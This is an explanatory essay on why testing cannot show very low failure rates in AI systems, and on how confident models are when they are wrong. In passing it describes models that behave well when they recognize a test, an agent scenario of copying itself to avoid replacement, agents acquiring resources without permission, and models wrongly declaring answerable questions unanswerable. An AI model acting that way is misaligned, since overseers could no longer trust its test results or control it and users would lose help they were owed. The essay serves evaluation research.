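Independence is the easiest condition to arrange, because a tester can draw questions at random from a large pool. A tester who instead writes 30 questions and asks each in 100 ways appears to have 3,000 trials. If the wording doesn't affect whether the answer is right, only 30 of those trials are independent, and a test with no errors gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate instead of 0.1%.

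But wording can matter a great deal, which makes it hard to choose representative test cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests in ordinary ways, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. Thousands of harmless answers to the first wording would not reveal the risk from the second.

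A failure rate applies to a system in a particular use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the possible inputs to a capable AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish its failure rate over all of them. Testers can bound the rate for a defined population of questions, but users will ask questions outside that population, and attackers will search for inputs that make the system fail.

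The gap is wider for agents, which act through tools instead of only writing replies. Many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that learns it will be replaced and has the chance to copy itself. A real agent would have to piece the situation together from emails, chats and files, and it would act instead of picking an answer. They argue against generalizing from a model's answers to an agent's behavior and call their case preliminary, but a tester who relies on the rule of three needs positive evidence that the two match.

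If a checker catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. No number of trials can bound how often a kind of failure occurs if the checker never catches that kind. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and warn that these judges make mistakes and could miss harm caused by a capable misaligned system.

Developers also change their systems, and a new version, a new tool or a rewritten system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can alter the failure rate. Trials of the old system are evidence about the new one only as far as there is reason to think the two are alike. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run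 the repaired software for a long time without failure.

The last assumption is the most troublesome, because some models can recognize a test. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes one, the tests it recognizes will produce a clean record however often it fails in use, and 3 million of them are no more informative than 30. Navaie notes that engineers in other high-reliability fields largely don't face this problem. Testers can randomize questions and freeze the model version, but running more trials doesn't make a test realistic or stop a model from recognizing it.

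### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-low failure rates

Even when these assumptions hold, the testing required soon becomes impossibly long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. That means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

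Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that software will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This equals one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of surviving the next billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer with a strong prior belief needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. An observer who claims an even chance of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed essentially that before the testing began.

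Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

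Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team to handle, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Similarly, a language model that checks another may fail on the same inputs.

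A good track record adds little support for a claim of near certainty. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which is well short of near certainty.

Cheaper computing has since made it possible to simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and found their basic message still valid. With enough simulated trials, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that others had read into their work, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

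### One in a billion in aviation

Civil aviation nevertheless uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions, that goal allows each one in a billion hours. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, describes the number in the European rules as an approximate value for the term "extremely improbable".

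Nobody measures this rate before an aircraft enters service. For hardware, engineers estimate how often parts fail and use a model of the design to calculate how often they would fail in a dangerous combination. For example, two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, if their failures are independent. The calculated rate must meet the target, but it is only as accurate as the model and its assumptions. The American regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement. Under the European rules, designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is.

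Littlewood and Strigini report that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excluded software faults. They quote a 1992 draft of the avionics software standard that set no numerical error rates because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. The standard prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that could not show it had been achieved.

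Even decades of service would barely test the target. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time. If it had no such failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target.

Another option is to design the wider system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well its makers had built it, so separate systems had to provide the rest of the protection. This seems a better model for AI than the aviation figure because, as Navaie argues, AI alignment lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would give a target like 10⁻⁹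 a clear meaning.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Recent methods try to learn more from each test than whether the system passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a probability p for each query, namely the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe when asked once may have a p of one in 10,000. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Among the riskiest queries, the share with a score above ψ should follow

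$$\ln \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend it. About one query in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a, so they forecast this score for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

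Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% came that close and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

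The forecasts depend on future queries coming from the same population as the test queries and on the line staying straight. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for increases in query volume of up to a thousandfold, and they expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, because a trend that fits the range anyone can test may not hold beyond it.

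### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues' method requires a probability for each query, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

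To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure if the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely to give it as the original. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful and each has that weight, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%.

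The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It relies on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The checks used at most 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹².

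An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), compared two ways to estimate how often a randomly drawn input leads to a particular rare output. It tested them on small models that always output their most probable next token. One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the rare token and corrected the estimate for the search. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated to the rare token. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

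One of the extrapolation methods splits the activations for each input into a part that points towards the rare token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, explains that recombining the parts is valid only if they are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. If the parts that jointly produce the rare token tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

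### Certificates for multi-step agents

The worry with agents is often that they could complete a long task, such as acquiring resources without permission. Testers can divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time.

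Their example uses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case that fits this record has the same success rate p at every milestone, with

$$(1-p)^{40}=0.025$$

so p is 8.8%. The chance of four successes in a row is then p⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 clean runs, compared with 40 short ones here.

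A deployed agent may try many times, so the number of attempts also matters. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and a run of four can begin at B − 3 places in B attempts. The chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises that limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports a chance below 1% for no more than 10 attempts.

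These savings depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests do not check. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in use must be no higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened so far. The agent must also have no other route to the goal.

A hidden common cause would make the assumption false, much as shared difficulties did for the separately written programs. Suppose that something, perhaps a leaked password, makes every attempt succeed in 1% of deployments, and that every attempt fails in the rest. Tests of single milestones would show a success rate of 1%. Multiplying the rates for two milestones in a row gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2024 report by Højmark and colleagues that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents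 complete whole tasks.

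## How often models are wrong when they say they are nearly certain

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before testing eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. GPT-4o got 97% of 995 science questions right while stating 92% confidence on average. On 86 logic puzzles from an American law school entrance exam it got 36% right, yet its average confidence fell only to 86%.

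Science questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92%.

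Michael and colleagues attribute this to noise. Confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder. They measured this with a slope that is about 0 if confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and about 1 if it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Memory may account for some of the reasoning models' advantage, since an automated check found that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearly used specific life-table figures in about 71% of their answers.

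Because of the hard-easy effect, answers given with the same near-certain confidence can have different error rates on different tests. On BoolQ, a set of 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.35% but got 84.9% right, so it was wrong 23 times as often as that average implied. An average that high means that at most 6.5% of its answers had a stated confidence below 90%. Even if all of those were wrong, at least 9% of the answers at 90% or more were wrong too. OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate on the same questions (86%), but its stated confidence averaged only 83%.

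### Agents looking for evidence

Newer models make similar errors when they have to find the answer themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The models searched the folder with software tools, answered, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, and in the "buried" condition it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model tried each question three times per condition, for up to 123 answers. These are the results for answers given at 90% confidence or more:

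| Model | Evidence | Answers at 90% or more | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | clean | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| | buried | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | clean | 122 of 122 | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| | buried | 103 of 123 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | clean | 104 of 117 | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| | buried | 101 of 123 | 97.4% | 78.2% |
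| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | clean | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| | buried | 81 of 122 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | clean | 98 of 123 | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| | buried | 85 of 123 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | clean | 105 of 123 | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| | buried | 76 of 123 | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The three models that reported the highest confidence in this band were wrong 14% to 22% of the time. The other three averaged 93% to 95% confidence and were wrong 5% to 11% of the time, which is close to what they claimed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the extreme case. With clean evidence, it gave each of its 122 answers at least 90% confidence and averaged 99.9%. That average implies about 0.1 errors, but it made 18.

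Burying the evidence made most of the models use the top confidence band less often. It also lowered accuracy within that band for all six models, by between 1 and 7 points, while their average confidence there fell by less than 2 points.

Sánchez also gave five of these models a short chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it got 97.1% of 102 answers right, so anyone who tested it only on charts would have called it well calibrated. In the document test, its average confidence was almost the same, but it was wrong about six times as often.

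In the document test, the marking program marked some correct answers wrong because they were in forms not on its list, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez found that accepting such equivalents would change 46 wrong marks to right, about one in six of all the wrong marks in the table's twelve rows. Two of the 41 questions were also defective.

Faulty marking matters most for claims of near certainty. If a marker rejects 2% of right answers, a model that is right 99.9% of the time appears to be wrong 2.1% of the time, or 21 times as often as it claims. Even allowing for faulty marking, Gemini's 99.9% is unlikely to be accurate, because nearly all of its 18 errors would have to be marking mistakes. When Sánchez provisionally re-marked the buried condition, the share of wrong answers stated at 80% or more fell from 72% to about 50%.

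### Models that avoid the top of the scale

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, gave twelve models four decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land had changed, for example whether a forest had shrunk or a lake had grown. The data could settle 226 of the questions, and each model tried each of them three times. The models differed enormously in how often they stated 90% or more. In this table, the numbers of answers are estimates from the published percentages:

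| Model | Share of answers at 90% or more | Approximate number | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 13 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 9.7% | 65 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 210 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 270 | 98.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 330 | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 280 | 96.4% |
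| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 600 | 84.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 350 | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 36.4% | 140 | 80.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 80 | 80.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got all 13 of its answers in this band right, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of 20%. Opus understates its confidence. It gave more than a third of its answers a confidence below 70%, and 79% of those were right. A user who accepted only answers at 90% or more would get almost no errors from Opus but would discard nearly all of its right answers.

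Gemini 3 Flash has the opposite fault. It gave about 90 wrong answers with at least 90% confidence. Some questions needed only a calculation from the supplied measurements, while others required mapping a change from the images. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92% on the first kind to 66% on the second, but its average confidence fell only from 94% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 13.5 points and its confidence by 11, so its confidence was a much better guide than Gemini's to which answers to check.

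Zhang and colleagues then altered one satellite's readings for 22 questions, usually by scaling them up or down. A model could detect each alteration by comparing that satellite with another. In 200 cases, a model had answered the original question correctly all three times, and in 107 of these it failed at least once with the altered data. In the runs that went wrong, average confidence was 79%, compared with 86% with the original data. The models' confidence mostly reflected their analysis of the numbers and took little account of the chance that the numbers were wrong.

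### Naming authors and solving conjectures

The hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard tasks, but there are exceptions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 27% of recently published texts, but its average confidence was only 17%. In the quarter of cases where it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

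The Claude models rarely made confident mistakes. Answers that were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2 and 0.4% from Opus 5.5, compared with 3.3% from Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are shares of all answers, not error rates among confident ones, but DeepSeek's error rate among confident answers must be high. It had the highest average confidence of the five models tested, yet it named the right reviewer for only 5.4% of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews, which made up most of the texts. Assuming it made confident mistakes on those reviews at about the same rate as overall, close to half of its confident answers there were wrong even if it was confident every time it was right.

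Models also misjudge what they will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling, all in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all over about three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues left out five conjectures with faulty statements and eight that had already been settled before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself.

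For the other 87, the model's average stated chance was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10%. That is a remarkable result for research mathematics and a very poor one for calibration. Its forecasts did have some value for choosing what to work on:

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
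| 90% | 1 | 0 |

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It reduced the one conjecture at 90% confidence to a set of inequalities that it then could not prove. A single case is almost no evidence of how reliable the model is at 90% confidence.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the model chose the conjectures. It searched a large field for problems it judged it could solve, and such a search favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model might be less overconfident on conjectures chosen by a mathematician.

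### Forecasts of real events

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. The questions all resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the answers.

Nel gives two sets of figures for the highest confidence levels, and they seem to contradict each other. In one table, the models are wrong on 15% to 32% of forecasts made with more than 90% confidence. In another, GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 33.7% in the top confidence band, which would make it wrong about two times out of three, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is even less accurate.

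The conflict comes from the instructions. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". The second table takes these numbers literally, so its "accuracy" is the share of events that happened. GPT-5.2's totals confirm this, because the "right" answers across all its bands add up to 121, the number of questions that resolved "yes", while the model answered 196 correctly.

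GPT-5.2 clearly read the instruction differently. It answered "yes" to only 69 questions but gave a number above 50 for 299 questions, so it was mostly stating its confidence in whatever answer it had given. A correct "no" at 95% therefore counts as a failure in the second table.

The first table treats 5% and 95% as equally confident and checks whether the yes-or-no answer was right, so it works on either reading of the instruction. It supports these error rates above 90% confidence:

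| Model | Wrong above 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% |

All five models were therefore overconfident at the highest confidence levels, though much less than the second table suggests. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE, 0.395. That figure also depends on the literal reading, so the conclusion does not follow. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident overall, since its confidence averaged 80% but only 65% of its answers were right.

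### Near 0%, and claims that something cannot be done

A forecast of 3% is as extreme as one of 97%, and Nel's data include some of these low forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction more closely than GPT-5.2, since it gave 123 numbers above 50 and answered "yes" 109 times. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. That average implies that about two would happen, but seven did. Qwen3 gave 73 events a chance below 10%, with an average of 3.9%, and 26 of them happened, about nine times as many as its forecasts implied. Because these results group together all forecasts below 10%, they do not show how often an event happens when a model gives it a 1% or 0.1% chance.

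A model can also claim to be nearly certain that a statement is false. In one test, Michael and colleagues gave models 1,790 answers to questions, each with a short passage of context, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. About 48% of the answers were false, so a capable model should often have given probabilities near zero. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 96%. Even if it gave 100% to every true answer, it would have averaged about 91% on the false ones. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02, so the task was not too hard for models of that generation.

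Models can also be wrong when they say that a question can't be answered. EarthRecord has 226 answerable questions and 12 for which the right response is "insufficient evidence", because the satellites made too few clear observations. GPT-6 Astra gave that response in all 36 of its attempts at the 12, but Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply that it also did so in about 88 attempts at answerable questions, so about seven in ten of its claims of insufficient evidence were wrong. The share was about three in four for GPT-6.1 Terra and one in five for Claude Opus 5.5. These shares would be lower on a test with more unanswerable questions.

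These claims were often hasty. On questions about what was on the ground, Astra and Terra typically gave up after using their tools two or three times, nearly always without looking at an image. Astra declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, never declined an answerable question, but it recognized an unanswerable one in only 5 of 36 attempts.

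The conjecture study includes a small test of a related kind of claim, that a problem is unsolved. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra described 97 of its 100 conjectures as open, and Khaitan and colleagues found that published work had already settled five of them. The satellite study and the conjecture study both show that models make false claims of impossibility or absence, but neither reports a probability for such claims. So they don't show whether a model that says it is 99.9% sure that something is impossible is wrong once in 1,000 times or once in ten.

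### When the model says "certainly"

Most users see a model's confidence expressed only in phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely", never as a percentage. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often three models from 2024 were wrong when they used such phrases. They gave each model 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, three times per language with different example questions in the prompt. The examples led the model to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings sorted those of the two Llama models. "Strong" meant absolute or nearly absolute certainty, as in "I am 100% sure it is".

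When the models used strong expressions of certainty, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. If "100% sure" means at least a 99% chance of being right, even GPT-4o was wrong about 15 times as often as it should have been. The strength of the expression was also little help in deciding which answers to trust, because GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate with strong expressions than with weaker ones, and the Llama models were about equally accurate either way.

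Results also varied by language. GPT-4o used strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin answers, and 18% of those answers were wrong. In English, it used them in 42% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong. In Japanese, most of its expressions were weak. Rathi and colleagues note that these differences roughly match how speakers of these languages use such phrases. A word-for-word translation of "certainly" can therefore have a different error rate from the original.

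These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Still, GPT-4o's 15% error rate when it used its strongest words of certainty is about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's error rate when it stated 90% confidence or more in the 2026 satellite study.

### The way of asking, and the range above 99%

How often a model gives an extreme probability depends on how the tester asks for it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short descriptions of everyday scenes and asked how likely a further statement about each scene was to be true. Sometimes the model gave a single probability, and sometimes it gave five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. In all 15 setups, the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% was lower with the second method, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

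An average of several estimates is less extreme than its most extreme member, so less extreme answers need not mean that the models judged better. Because the scenes had no known true probabilities, the study cannot show whether the answers that moved away from the extremes had been overconfident. Where right answers exist, a similar method can help, as it did when Llama 3.3 listed three candidate answers on SimpleQA. But the method may also hide a well-founded 99.9% among less certain figures.

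Results for one model on one task are also a poor guide to other models and tasks. A DeepSeek Flash model rarely claimed 90% confidence or more about satellite data and was right every time it did, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most confident and least accurate model at naming authors. The recent Claude models were cautious on both tasks, but the older Claude Sonnet 4 was far too ready to accept false answers.

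Few of these measurements test confidence above 99%. Most of the studies group everything from 90% upwards into one band, and the models often skip the values between 95% and 100% because they round. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from Michael and colleagues' chat models were multiples of 5%. The closest thing to a direct test comes from the clean documents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 99.9% but about one in seven of its answers was wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra has the best record on a sizeable number of answers, with about one error in 210 at 90% confidence or more. Even if those answers had all been independent, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be a little over 2%, which is too high to support a claim of 99%.

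## How training pushes models towards stated certainty

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and rewards it for calibrated token probabilities. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, and much of this stage rewards answers that people like or that a marking program accepts.

### Pretraining rewards calibration

During pretraining, the loss on each token is the log score of the model's prediction, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives each possible token its actual probability of coming next.

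Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how this loss works against miscalibration. Take the group A of all texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability. Suppose the model gives the group a total probability of 90%, but only 80% of real text falls in it. Now multiply the model's probabilities for the group by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss L is

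$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\hat p(A)-p(A)=0.90-0.80=0.10$$

where p̂ is the model's probability and p the real one. The slope is positive, so lowering s reduces the loss, and this remains true until the gap closes. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, which makes it weaker than a guarantee of zero ECE.

A model calibrated in this way can still make false statements. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may spread its probability over many dates, but it writes a single date with no sign of that uncertainty.

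Early measurements fitted this picture. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability they gave the token "true", known as P(True). *Know When You're Wrong* reports that models could judge their own claims this way, and that calibration improved when the prompt contained more examples. Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

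Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the token probabilities of all four options. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. These are averages over the six models:

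| Version | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but tripled their calibration error, and the chat template increased that error slightly more. Because post-training combines several methods, this comparison cannot show which of them increased the error.

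### How human feedback can raise stated confidence

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers with the same loss as pretraining. RLHF often follows. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices by minimizing

$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen})-R(\text{rejected})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

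The function σ turns the difference in reward between two answers into a predicted chance that a person would prefer one to the other. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the language model so that its answers get more reward.

A common explanation of overconfidence starts with the people. Suppose raters who don't check the date choose "the treaty was signed in 1648" over "I think the treaty was signed in 1648" 60% of the time. The reward model learns to give the flat version about 0.41 more reward, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the flat version by

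$$e^{0.41/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that used to hedge in half of such answers would hedge in fewer than 2% of them, even though raters preferred the hedged answer 40% of the time.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias in reward models but did not test the raters. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, which marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a confidence score to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. The prompt explained the scale.

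When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was one marked as worse. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

The data used to train reward models rarely include numerical confidence scores, so this bias probably did not result from people judging such scores. The reward models may have generalized from a preference for confident wording, but the experiment does not show where the bias came from.

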